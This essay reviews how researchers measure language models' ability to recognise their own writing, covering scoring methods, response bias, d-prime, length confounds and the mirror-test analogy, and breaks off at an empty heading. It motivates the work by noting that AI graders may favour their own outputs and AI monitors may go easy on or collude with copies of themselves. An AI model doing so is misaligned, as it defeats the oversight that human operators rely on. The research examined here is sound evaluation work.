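# What a language model's self-recognition score shows about how it recognises its own writing

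## How self-recognition is tested and scored

Self-recognition is a language model's ability to tell text that it wrote from text that a person or another model wrote. Interest in it grew once developers began to use language models to grade and monitor the output of other models. A grader that can recognise its own answers may score them higher, and a monitor that can recognise a copy of itself may be lenient with it or even collude with it (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Generated Text Recognition*). The self-recognition score depends heavily on how researchers ask the model to identify its own writing and how they count its answers, so a headline figure means little to a reader who knows neither.

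In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use "self" to mean only that the same underlying model wrote the text and now judges it. They don't claim that the model has any notion of itself. The model usually judges the text in a new conversation, with no record of having written it, so it can rely only on the text, the surrounding prompt and what it learned in training.

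### Some vocabulary

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At zero it always takes the most probable token, and at one it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities.

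Developers first train a model only to predict text, most of it written by humans, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model, which acts as an assistant. Chat models work on conversations that special markers divide into user turns and assistant turns. A researcher can put text into an assistant turn as if the model had written it, and this inserted text is called a prefill.

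A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. We can treat this list as a point in a space of many dimensions, where some directions correlate with recognisable properties of the text or of the answer the model is about to give. Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Ablation means removing the direction, to see whether the behaviour depends on it. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) applies both methods to a small chat model's judgements of authorship.

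### One test from start to finish

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles from each of two public datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which pair each article with a human-written summary. They had three chat models (Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) summarise the same articles at temperature zero. They then adjusted punctuation and initial capitals to match the human summaries, so that these differences could not reveal the author. Each article then had four summaries, and any model's own summary could be compared with the human one or with another model's.

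The other common way to produce texts is continuation. Laine and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as one task in the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. According to Ackerman and Panickssery, who reused part of the dataset, the model receives the opening of a human text, from a source such as the EU AI Act or Reddit, and writes a plausible continuation. It later has to distinguish that continuation from the human author's or another model's. Ackerman and Panickssery describe this as more challenging than the summary task, and they used longer excerpts than the original study to give the model more to judge by. The task may be harder partly because a model continuing a Reddit post is imitating somebody else, which leaves less room for its own habits.

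Self-recognition scores depend a good deal on the comparison text. A model that can tell machine prose from human prose will do well against human summaries, even if it can't tell its own writing from that of other models. In the news-summary test, all three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones.

In the pairwise format, the model receives two texts and picks the one it wrote. St. Amand and colleagues give the model the original request and both responses. They tell it that one of the responses "was originally produced by you in another conversation" and that a different language model generated the other. They then ask, "Which response is your original output?", and instruct the model to reply with only the number 1 or 2. In the individual format, the model receives one text and accepts or rejects it as its own. For this format, St. Amand and colleagues also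 tell the model that half the responses in the pool are its own.

Earlier studies always put all of this in a single user message. St. Amand and colleagues added a version in which the candidate texts appear in assistant turns. The conversation contains the user's request and a response, then the same request and a second response. A final user message tells the model that someone has replaced one of its two answers and asks which one is original. Both answers are in fact pre-recorded, though the model did write one of them earlier. The setup resembles trusted editing, a safety technique in which a weaker but trusted model rewrites a stronger model's output. In that setting, it would matter if the stronger model noticed the change.

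The word "you" in these prompts is ambiguous. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, with no system prompt to tell them. In these quick experiments, the models identified with their family but did not know their tier or version. A model that does not know its version has no firm basis for disowning a text by its predecessor, so a test that makes it choose between its own text and its predecessor's may require knowledge it has no means of getting.

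### From answers to a score

Models tend to favour the option in a particular position, first or second, regardless of content. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice on 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 58% and Llama 2 on 89%, which means Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position. The standard remedy is to present every pair in both orders and combine the results.

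Researchers combine the results from the two orderings in different ways. Since the answer is a single token, they can read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" instead of recording only which is higher. Suppose a model gives its own text a probability of 0.8 when that text comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. Panickssery and colleagues average the two, which yields 0.55, slightly above chance. Ackerman and Panickssery count how often the model's own text gets the higher probability, which here is in one of the two orderings, or 50%. Panickssery and colleagues also tried discarding every pair for which the model chooses a different text when the order is swapped, which would exclude this pair. All three rules are defensible, but two papers that use different rules can report different numbers for the same behaviour.

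The probabilities are even more useful when the model judges one text at a time. In 2024, GPT-4 almost never claimed a summary, even its own. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 after its own summary and 0.01 after Llama 2's (invented figures). It would answer "no" to both. Panickssery and colleagues divide the probability for its own text by the sum of the two, which gives 0.67 and shows a difference that the answers don't. Ackerman and Panickssery similarly check only which text received the higher probability of "yes". But such scores don't describe what the model would tell a user.

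### Why raw accuracy misleads

GPT-4's reluctance is a case of response bias, a tendency to answer "mine" or "not mine" whatever the text. This bias can make the most obvious score, the percentage of correct answers, misleading when a test has unequal numbers of the model's own texts and other texts. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models wrote 100 texts each, and every model was asked about all 1,000. Nine in ten texts were therefore somebody else's, so a model that always answered "not mine" would score 90% without recognising anything. The ten models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500, both below that 90%.

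The "no" answers are also weak evidence that a model can't recognise its own writing. Outside a laboratory, almost every text a model is given was written by someone else, and in their main condition Bai and colleagues did not tell the models what was in the pool. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". That is a sensible policy, but it is almost no evidence of whether GPT-5 could have distinguished the texts if forced to choose.

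The way out is to keep two kinds of answer apart. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of a model's own texts that it claims. The false-claim rate, *F*, is the share of other authors' texts that it claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of other authors' texts that the model correctly rejects:

balanced accuracy = (*H* + (1 − *F*)) / 2

St. Amand and colleagues score their individual format by giving own and foreign texts half the weight each, so always answering "no" gives (0 + 1)/2, or 50%, and so does always answering "yes". Bai and colleagues report accuracy and F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of claims that are correct. Always answering "no" gives an F1 of zero, but a bias towards "yes" can raise the score. In Bai and colleagues' pool, a model that claimed every text would reach an F1 of about 18%, against 10% for one that claimed a random tenth.

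Balanced accuracy still has a weakness, which d-prime (written d′) repairs. The idea comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people detect faint signals. Imagine that each text produces some quantity of evidence for "mine". The amounts for a model's own texts form one bell curve, those for foreign texts form another of the same width, and the model answers "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. A cautious model has a high threshold and an eager one a low threshold. That is response bias. What we want to know is how far apart the two curves are, and d′ is that distance, measured in standard deviations:

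d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.253 and z(0.3) is −0.524. A model that labels 60% of its own texts and 30% of the others as its own therefore has a d′ of 0.253 + 0.524, or about 0.78. At a d′ of zero, the model cannot tell the two sets apart. The table compares this model with two others on a pool like that of Bai and colleagues, with 100 of the model's own texts and 900 others. The figures are made up for illustration.

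| Behaviour | Hit rate | False-claim rate | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% | undefined |
| Cautious: claims 10 own texts, 18 foreign | 10% | 2% | 89.2% | 54% | 0.77 |
| Eager: claims 60 own texts, 270 foreign | 60% | 30% | 69% | 65% | 0.78 |

Raw accuracy ranks the three models in exactly the wrong order. Balanced accuracy does better, but it scores the cautious model near chance and the eager one well above it. Their d′ shows that the two separate the texts equally well and differ only in their thresholds. For the model that never claims a text, d′ is undefined because z(0) is minus infinity, so its answer probabilities are needed instead.

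In a pairwise test, the model needs no threshold because it can choose whichever text shows more evidence of being its own. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a d′ of 0.78 predicts about 71% correct. The cautious model would therefore score 54% on single texts and 71% on pairs, even though it can distinguish its own writing equally well in both tests. St. Amand and colleagues, who also find higher scores for pairs, suggest that seeing two texts side by side helps a model isolate the features that distinguish them. That may well be right, but some of the gap would appear even without this effect.

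A score can also fall reliably below chance, which makes d′ negative. A model with such a score can tell the texts apart but claims the wrong ones, as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite both did on several of the datasets of St. Amand and colleagues. d′ also doesn't show what a model bases its claims on. A model that always claimed the longer text would have a high d′ wherever its own texts happened to be longer.

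### Conflicting studies, and the scores of 2026

The first results did not agree. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of two other models and humans with 73.5% accuracy. That same year, Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, and the models they tested picked whichever answer seemed best. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the continuation results of Laine and colleagues as mixed, with some models clearly above chance.

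St. Amand and colleagues argue that these studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Laine and colleagues showed models pairs of texts, one of them written by a human. Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answers to model-written security questions from other models' answers, sometimes with more than two options. Bai and colleagues, whose later results were also negative, showed one text at a time and again used only models for comparison. The successes tend to come from the easier conditions, but format cannot fully explain the conflict. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues that also used pairs, but of ten-sentence fables. GPT-4 scored below 50% and GPT-3.5 did better, so changing the kind of text was enough to reverse their ranking.

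In August 2026, St. Amand and colleagues published the broadest set of scores now available. They tested 21 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on responses to 250 prompts: summaries of how-to articles, everyday chat requests, questions on sensitive topics and programming problems. When pairs of texts appeared in a user message, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored roughly 80% or more on all four kinds of text, and Qwen 3.0 80B scored about 95% on the summaries. With single texts, most models dropped to near 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to eighth and Qwen 3.0 80B from third to twelfth, while Claude Opus 4.1 held up on everything except code and GPT-4.1 did well throughout. Putting the texts in assistant turns also lowered the typical score. These differences make it hard to give a single number for how well any of these models recognises itself, and the researchers advise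 developers to test a model under the conditions in which they will use it.

Developers can use the term "self-recognition" differently in their own reports. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) has a section on "self-recognition bias". Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour after being told that either an instance of Claude or another company's model had produced them. It was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 when told that the transcripts came from Claude. Because the prompt tells the model who produced each transcript, the figure measures favouritism rather than recognition.

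Newer models are good at naming authors. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) finds that Claude Opus 5.5 names the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A year earlier, the ten models tested by Bai and colleagues had to choose the exact author from a list of ten, and they were right 10 to 11% of the time, about what guessing gives. Picking a company is easier than picking a model, but the gap is very large. No one asked Opus 5.5 whether it had written the texts itself. Even so, a model that can recognise the style of Anthropic's models and knows that it is some version of Claude could pass most self-recognition tests in which the other text comes from another company's model, but fail when it comes from an older Claude.

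## What it would mean for a model to know its own style

Ackerman and Panickssery caution that a model can pass a self-recognition test without knowing how it writes. They distinguish "true" self-recognition, which requires knowledge of one's own writing style, from "discriminability", which requires a judge only to notice a consistent difference between two sets of texts, or to sense that some texts are more human-like than others. A score alone does not show which of the two produced it.

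### From a score to a claim about knowledge

Written out in full, the tempting inference runs as follows:

1. The model scores above chance on a self-recognition task.
2. A model can score above chance only if it can tell its own texts from the others in the test.
3. The best explanation of this ability is own-style knowledge: the model stores information about regular features of its own output and uses it to attribute text to itself.
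4. So the model has own-style knowledge.

Premise 1 is a measurement, and a large enough test can put it beyond reasonable doubt. Premise 2 is close to arithmetic, because a model whose choices have no connection with who wrote the texts will get about half of the pairs right. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on premise 3.

Suppose that a model picks its own summary in 75% of pairs, and that its summary also happens to be the longer one in 75% of pairs (invented figures). A judge that always picked the longer text would score 75% too. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the score should move us from one explanation towards the other:

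odds after the test = odds before the test × (probability of this score given own-style knowledge ÷ probability of this score given the length rule)

If both explanations predict 75%, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Testing ten thousand more pairs would make premise 1 more certain but wouldn't support premise 3. A score of 95% would be different because the length rule alone could not produce it, though length combined with a few other cues might. A rival explanation undermines premise 3 only if it predicts roughly the score the model got, not just any score above 50%. Even then, the model may know its own style, but the score isn't evidence that it does.

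Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to show that the scores predict sweating, but not that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl call an attribute that nobody can measure directly a construct, and a model's knowledge of its own style is a construct too. A test can therefore support the claim that a model will usually pick its own summary over a human one without supporting the claim that the model knows its own style. This is why Cronbach and Meehl insist that researchers validate inferences rather than tests.

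One of their examples closely resembles self-recognition. Researchers had measured "empathy" by asking judges to predict how a person they had briefly observed would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis then showed that the scores depended on attributes of the judge that affected how the judge saw anybody, so a high score was not evidence of skill at reading a particular person. Similarly, a model that claims every polished text as its own may score well because of how it treats texts in general. Research on language models often skips this kind of check. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

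In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that does well on the standard test and fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned to classify them by location. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would all have passed the original test. Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers not to credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains its behaviour. They adapt this principle from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1903.

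The advice is sound, but it isn't obvious which explanation is the simpler one here. Language models store a great deal about how many kinds of writers write, and post-training exposes a chat model to large amounts of text in the style it will later produce. Claude Opus 5.5, which is good at naming the company behind a text, must hold some information about the style of its own family. Storing facts about its own style is therefore not unusual for such a model, and Morgan's principle counts against premise 3 only if someone names a specific shortcut and shows that it predicts the score.

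Ackerman and Panickssery argue by elimination that Llama 3 8B has knowledge of its own style. They equalised text length, found that the model did not appear to use the predictability of the text, and concluded that the most likely remaining explanation was knowledge from prior exposure to its own outputs. This argument depends on having considered all the plausible alternatives, and they accept that their texts may still contain telltale features that nobody has spotted.

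Low scores also need careful interpretation. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes a system's competence, which is what it knows, from its performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet when psychologists show them an object that seems to float without support, they stare at it longer, as though surprised. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. A bias towards answering "no" can hide a language model's knowledge in the same way, and may partly explain the low scores that Bai and colleagues describe as fundamental failures of self-recognition.

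A model that does not know which version it is might also deny having written its own text, even if it knows in detail how that version writes. It would know the style but not that the style is its own. It falls short of knowing its own style only because it does not know which version it is.

### Four abilities

A self-recognition score can reflect several abilities that are easy to confuse. The table uses two sets of news summaries, one written by a model and one by a human.

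| Ability | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Telling two sets of texts apart, without knowing which is one's own | After someone shuffles the piles together, the model sorts them correctly but cannot say which pile it wrote |
| Self-attribution | Assigning the right set to oneself | The model picks the right pile, perhaps only because that pile sounds like an AI and it knows that it is one |
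| Own-style knowledge | Storing information about regular features of one's own output and using it to claim text | The model claims a summary because its own summaries usually end by mentioning what happens next, and this one does |
| Remembering an intention | Keeping track, while writing, of what one was about to write | Halfway through a summary about a flood, the model detects that someone has inserted a sentence about football |

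A model can distinguish its own texts from other people's without correctly identifying which are its own. Ackerman and Panickssery found a case of this in the base version of Llama 3 8B, which wrote longer summaries than the human authors did. The model used length to tell the summaries apart, but attributed the longer ones to someone else. It did worse on those summaries than after the researchers had made the lengths equal.

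*AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' self-knowledge, measures these two abilities separately. The model first receives a pair of texts by "Entity 1" and "Entity 2", one a human and the other the model itself. In the "groups" task, it must attribute a new pair of texts to the same two entities, which requires only discrimination. In the "who" task, it must identify which entity it is. This improves on a single score, but a model can still pass the "who" task without own-style knowledge, because the other author is always human and a general idea of what AI prose looks like is enough.

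A model can remember what it intended to write without any information about its style. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models largely settle on a topic before they write the first token of an answer to an open-ended prompt. When the researchers began the answer for them on a different topic, the models became less certain about what came next. An inserted sentence could match a model's style perfectly and still conflict with what the model was about to write. Similarly, people can recognise an old letter as their own because they remember writing it or because it sounds like them. In the usual self-recognition task, the model can't rely on memory and has only the text to judge from.

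### Hard cases

A judge that always picks the longer text has own-style knowledge if it does so because it has learned that its own answers run long. It might instead simply favour long texts, whatever the question. Both kinds of judge would give identical answers on every test. But if training had taught the model to write briefly, a judge that knew its own habits would pick the shorter text, while one that merely favoured length would still pick the longer. Own-style knowledge can therefore consist of a single fact about length, provided that the judgement would have changed to match if the model's style had been different.

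Unlike the base model, the chat version of Llama 3 8B treated greater length as a sign of its own work. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that this may have reflected true knowledge of its outputs rather than a flaw in the test. They may be right, but the model could only treat length as a sign of its own writing or of someone else's, and a model with a general preference for longer answers would also have chosen correctly.

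If a forger imitated the model so well that no feature of the text gave the forgery away, even a model with perfect knowledge of its own style would label the forgeries as its own, along with the texts it wrote, and score 50%. Similarly, a bank clerk who knows a customer's signature will accept a flawless copy. Knowing its style lets a model judge whether a text is written the way it writes, but the test measures whether it can identify the texts it wrote.

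The two questions can also have different answers when a model writes in a voice that isn't its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct summarise news articles as a series of characters. Answering as the Assistant, the default character that post-training gives a chat model, the model then put the probability that it was the author at 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. The pirate verdicts are wrong about authorship, since the same model wrote everything, but right about style. A model's "own style" therefore needs a definition. The sensible choice is the style of the Assistant, and Asvin G. likewise argues that if the model has a self at all, it is this character.

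Knowing its own style would not let a model tell its writing from that of a second copy of the same weights, because two copies given the same instructions write in the same style. Only a record or memory of the particular conversation could separate their work. In the ordinary test, the judge is always a second copy. If the self is a single conversation, every claim of authorship in these experiments is false. Most researchers count the shared weights as the self, and on that view the model is right to claim its copy's text.

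Given ten labelled examples in the prompt, a model could sort the remaining texts into its own and others' very well while storing nothing about its style. It would only be telling styles apart, with the prompt supplying the label for its own. Having this information in the prompt differs from having it in the weights, because the model loses it when the conversation ends. One could object that someone who learned their own habits by rereading old letters would surely know them, but that person keeps the knowledge afterwards. The difference matters in practice because a model that monitors other models will not usually have labelled samples of its own writing.

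### The mirror-test dispute

Animal psychologists have argued for decades about a test with the same logical structure. Gallup (1970), in *Chimpanzees*, gave chimpanzees long exposure to mirrors, marked them with red dye and reported evidence that they recognised their reflections, which monkeys did not appear to do. In the standard procedure, the experimenter anaesthetises the animal and marks a part of its body that it cannot see directly. After it wakes, observers count how often it touches the mark without a mirror and then with one. Gallup proposed that animals pass because they have a concept of themselves.

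Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, restated two objections from the year before. First, she doubted that the chimpanzees had used the mirror to find the marks. In every successful experiment, the period without the mirror came first, only hours after the anaesthetic, so the animals may have touched their faces more in the later period because they were more awake. The effects were also often small. In one study she cites, only one of 11 chimpanzees touched its marks more when the mirror was present. Second, she argued that even clear proof that chimpanzees used a mirror to inspect their bodies would not imply that they had a self-concept.

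Experiments could address Heyes's doubt about anaesthetic, and *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors* later reported data that falsified the central predictions of her account. Those data do not resolve her doubt about self-concepts, which is about interpretation. Pigeons present the same problem. As Nautilus recounts in *When Does a Consciousness Test Not Test for Consciousness*, B. F. Skinner and colleagues trained pigeons step by step to use a mirror to locate and peck at blue dots on their own chests. Bibs hid the dots from direct view. The birds technically passed, but the researchers declined to credit them with a self-concept.

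Controls for text length in a self-recognition task serve the same purpose as controls for anaesthetic in the mirror test for animals. They can show that a model detects something connected with authorship, but not what it detects or whether it stores anything about itself. The comparison has limits, because knowing its own style is much more modest than having a self-concept. A model could know its style in the same way that a reader knows a newspaper columnist's.

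*Kinesthetic-visual matching and the self-concept as explanations of mirror-self-recognition* defends the view that an animal in the mirror test recognises its reflection by matching the movement it sees to the movement it feels, which doesn't require a self-concept. For a language model reading a text, the nearest equivalent of felt movement is its own prediction of each next token.

### When a model finds its own text easy to predict

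A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text is often easy for it to predict. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. If a model claims a text as its own because the text was easy to predict, does it know its own style or only have one?

One case for saying that a model merely has a style, without knowing it, is that self-recognition may require very little. Any system that both writes and predicts text will tend to find its own output easy to predict, whether or not it represents anything about itself. Similarly, someone from Glasgow may find Glaswegian speech easy to follow without realising that they have an accent. Other people's writing can also be easy to predict, such as the opening of the Declaration of Independence for a model that has memorised it.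 It can even be easier to predict than the model's own writing. *LLM Self-Recognition (2026)* reports that human summaries tended to have lower perplexity for Ministral 3 8B Instruct than its own summaries did. Ease of prediction therefore looks like a poor candidate for self-knowledge.

However, the model's probabilities already reflect which words it favours, in what order and after what context, in more detail than any list of habits could. Requiring the model to store a separate note such as "I like short openings" would only add a second, worse copy of information it already has. Linguists credit native speakers with knowing their grammar, even though most could not state the rules and simply find some sentences odd. Speakers judge sentences with the same competence they use to produce them. If that counts as knowing a language, then judging a text by how well it fits one's own predictions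 could count as knowing a style.

The comparison with grammar seems right to me about where the information is, but having that information is not enough for the model to know its own style. The model must also use ease of prediction as a reason to claim the text, and what it uses must be specific to its own style. Ease of prediction alone is not specific enough, but it can be if the model compares the text's probability when writing as itself with its probability when playing a different writer. Suppose the model gives a famous phrase a probability of 0.9 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the phrase is no evidence about authorship. If it gives a stock closing phrase 0.6 as itself and 0.1 as the other writer, the ratio is 6, which favours its own authorship. A model that claimed texts on this basis would be using information about what sets its writing apart, and it would be hard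 to deny that it knew its style.

Some evidence suggests that models do more than claim any text they find easy to predict. In Asvin G.'s experiments, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct almost never claimed to have written memorised passages, although it had very little uncertainty about each next token when reading them. When the model played a distinctive character such as a pirate, its claims tracked how much less uncertain it was when reading the text as the pirate than when reading it as the Assistant. Asvin G. interprets this as an implicit likelihood-ratio test with the Assistant as the standard alternative, but notes that the evidence is correlational and that the circuits responsible have not been identified.

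This comparison cannot explain the judgements that matter most, which are the Assistant's own, because comparing the Assistant with itself always gives zero. The Assistant's claims do follow a different comparison, between its own uncertainty and that of the character who wrote the text. But to make that comparison directly, the model would already need some idea of who the writer was.

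## Length, formatting and other surface cues

Chat models often write longer texts than people do, so a model that tends to claim the longer text as its own can appear to recognise its writing. Ackerman and Panickssery encountered this problem in 2024 when they tested Llama 3 8B Instruct.

The texts came from four datasets, each with 1,000 texts except DOLLY, which had 1,188. CNN/DailyMail and XSUM provided news summaries. The human summaries are three or four short sentences or phrases in CNN/DailyMail and a single sentence in XSUM. DOLLY has people's answers to requests to summarise a Wikipedia article or extract information from it, and the Situational Awareness Dataset provided continuations. In every dataset, Llama had to tell its own version from the human one. For the news summaries, the comparison texts also included versions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, two Llama 2 chat models and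 Llama's own base model.

In the pairwise format, with the texts at their original lengths, Llama distinguished its own writing from human writing more often than chance in all four datasets. It also distinguished its writing from other models' writing more often than chance in every dataset except the continuations. Ackerman and Panickssery found these scores surprisingly high and looked for a reason.

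They found one such cue in the lengths of the texts. Llama's typical news summary was 1.5 times as long as the human one, and its typical continuation was 1.4 times as long. The humans wrote more only on DOLLY, where Llama's answers were about 0.7 times as long as theirs. The longer Llama's text was relative to the human one, the more probability Llama tended to put on having written it. The correlation was 0.10 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.21 on XSUM and 0.41 on DOLLY, but on the continuations it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. These correlations may understate the role of length, because a model that simply picks the longer text need not be more confident when the gap is large.

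### Making the lengths equal

Ackerman and Panickssery tried two ways of removing length as a cue. They either kept only texts that happened to be the same length across authors, or cut every text to a fixed number of characters. They cut every text because one that broke off would be easy to tell from one that ended properly. The two methods gave similar results, and they used trimming from then on because it left them more texts.

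Once the lengths were equal, Llama largely lost the ability to distinguish its own text from that of other models, except for its base model, whose output can be garbled. It still distinguished its own text from human text better than chance, though usually by a smaller margin than before. On DOLLY its score rose, because the human answers there had been longer and Llama's tendency to claim the longer text had lowered its score.

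Length therefore explains part of Llama's success against humans and most of its success against other models. But trimming doesn't remove every cue related to length, because a writer who plans 300 words will usually have covered less material in the first 100 than one who plans 120. Trimming also removes endings, where a model may have some of its most regular habits, so the trimmed test could understate the model's real ability to recognise its own writing.

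Researchers who build detectors for machine-written text also have to deal with length differences. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) treats these differences as a trivial shortcut and cuts the longer text in each pair to the token count of the shorter one. The lengths then match, but only the longer text breaks off wherever the count runs out, which can reveal which text was cut. Ackerman and Panickssery avoided this cue by cutting every text.

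### "Longer means mine"

The base version of Llama 3 8B attributed the longer summary to someone else. Ackerman and Panickssery think that it detected a difference between the summaries but misinterpreted it, and that the chat model had learned in post-training how its own writing differed.

Getting the direction right is weak evidence that a model knows its own habits. A model that guesses will be right half the time. If a model that knows its own habits is always right, the fraction in Bayes' rule is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and even odds become two to one. Thousands more pairs would not help, because a model can guess once and apply the same guess to all of them. If the rival explanation is a general preference for long answers, which also gives the right direction every time, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change.

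On DOLLY, Llama's own answers were shorter than the human ones, but it still tended to choose the longer text. Detailed knowledge of its own style would have included the fact that it keeps this sort of answer short. At best, Llama had learned only that it usually writes more than people do. That would still count as own-style knowledge, but a general preference for longer text would produce the same mistake, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

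### One text at a time

In the individual format, the model judges one text at a time, so it can't compare the lengths of two candidates. Ackerman and Panickssery showed Llama each text with the source article (or the opening, for continuations) and the writer's instructions. They counted how often it gave a higher probability of "yes" to its own version than to the human one. They also ran a version in which they showed Llama only the text and told it that half the texts in the pool were its own. For this version they added answers to Quora questions, leaving out any answers that contained words such as "I".

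| Texts | Chat model, with context | Chat model, text alone | Base model, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 57.2% | 53.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM one-sentence summaries | 61.0% | 40.6% | 50.3% |
| DOLLY answers | 52.3% | 52.2% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 65.6% | 48.5% |
| Quora answers | not reported | 62.3% | not reported |

With context, the chat model beat chance on three of the four sets. On the fourth, DOLLY, it scored 52.3%, which could easily be luck (p = 0.36). The paper's p-values fit about 400 comparisons per set, which gives each score a margin of error of roughly five points either way, so the gap between DOLLY and CNN/DailyMail may be due to chance. Even on the continuations, where it scored best, the model was right only about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing. Ackerman and Panickssery report that a larger model, Claude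 3.5 Sonnet, was better than Llama at recognising its own text on DOLLY.

The base model scored at chance throughout. If the chat model were only judging whether a text seemed familiar from the human prose it had read, the base model should have done just as well. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore conclude that the chat model draws on experience from post-training. The base model could also barely tell the chat model's text from human text, so the similarity between its own prose and a human's can't be the only reason it failed.

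The contrast does suggest that post-training supplied something, which might have been knowledge of Llama's own style or of how AI assistants write in general. It might instead have been the ability to make sense of the question, since "did you write this?" may mean very little to a base model.

Removing the context did not change Llama's score on the continuations, which run to about 400 tokens, so whatever cue it used there was in the text itself. On the one-sentence XSUM summaries, its score fell from 61.0% to 40.6%, reliably below chance. Llama detected some difference between its own sentences and the human ones but used it the wrong way round, as the base model had done with length.

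Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the context helped Llama to override this first impression. They had included the article partly so that Llama could consider which facts it would have picked out of the story. If it did so, it recognised its choice of content on XSUM, not its style. The 40.6% score is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Llama stores a reliable description of its own prose. Such a description should be less useful with only 20 to 30 words to judge, but the score should then drift towards 50%, not below it.

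### Its own prose, or any AI's?

With length controlled, Llama could distinguish its own text from a human's but mostly not from another model's. This suggests a simpler explanation, that Llama recognises AI prose in general. A model with that ability would produce the same results if it also classified itself as an AI.

Ackerman and Panickssery consider the same pattern consistent with "true" self-recognition. Developers train chat models on human feedback in similar ways, so the models may end up writing alike, and even a model that knew its own style could mistake another's text for its own. That is quite possible, but the other explanation also predicts the pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence for one over the other. The test that could provide evidence that Llama knows its own style compares its text with other models' text of equal length, and Llama mostly failed it.

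Recent models can spot AI prose well enough to pass a self-recognition test in which the other texts are by humans. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write 1,000 texts each, on prompts matched to 1,000 human texts. They told the models to use plain prose without headings or lists and to aim for a set length, usually 150 to 300 words, which should have removed the most obvious cues. Every model then judged whether each text came from a human or a machine. The eight models from 2026 were right about 94% of the time on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 99% of the time.

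The models were not consistently more accurate on their own texts. Yuan and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on its own texts with its accuracy on texts by other models of the same generation. Four models did significantly better on their own, by 0.9 to 5.9 percentage points, and three did significantly worse, by 5.1 to 8.2 points. None of the 15 models did best on its own texts. These results cast doubt on an earlier, smaller study by Ji and colleagues (2025), which tested six models and reported an advantage for a model's own text.

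The models in this experiment judged whether a text was written by a human or a machine, so the results don't show what they would have said if asked whether they had written it themselves. A detector that is right 99% of the time also has almost no room to do better on its own texts. But GPT-5.5 identified text by other models, Claude and Qwen, as machine-written almost without error.

An ability to recognise AI prose in general can't explain every high score. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 80% in St. Amand and colleagues' pairwise test, where the other texts also came from AI models. Both models must have responded to some difference between one AI's answers and another's, though not necessarily in style.

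### Which cues models go by

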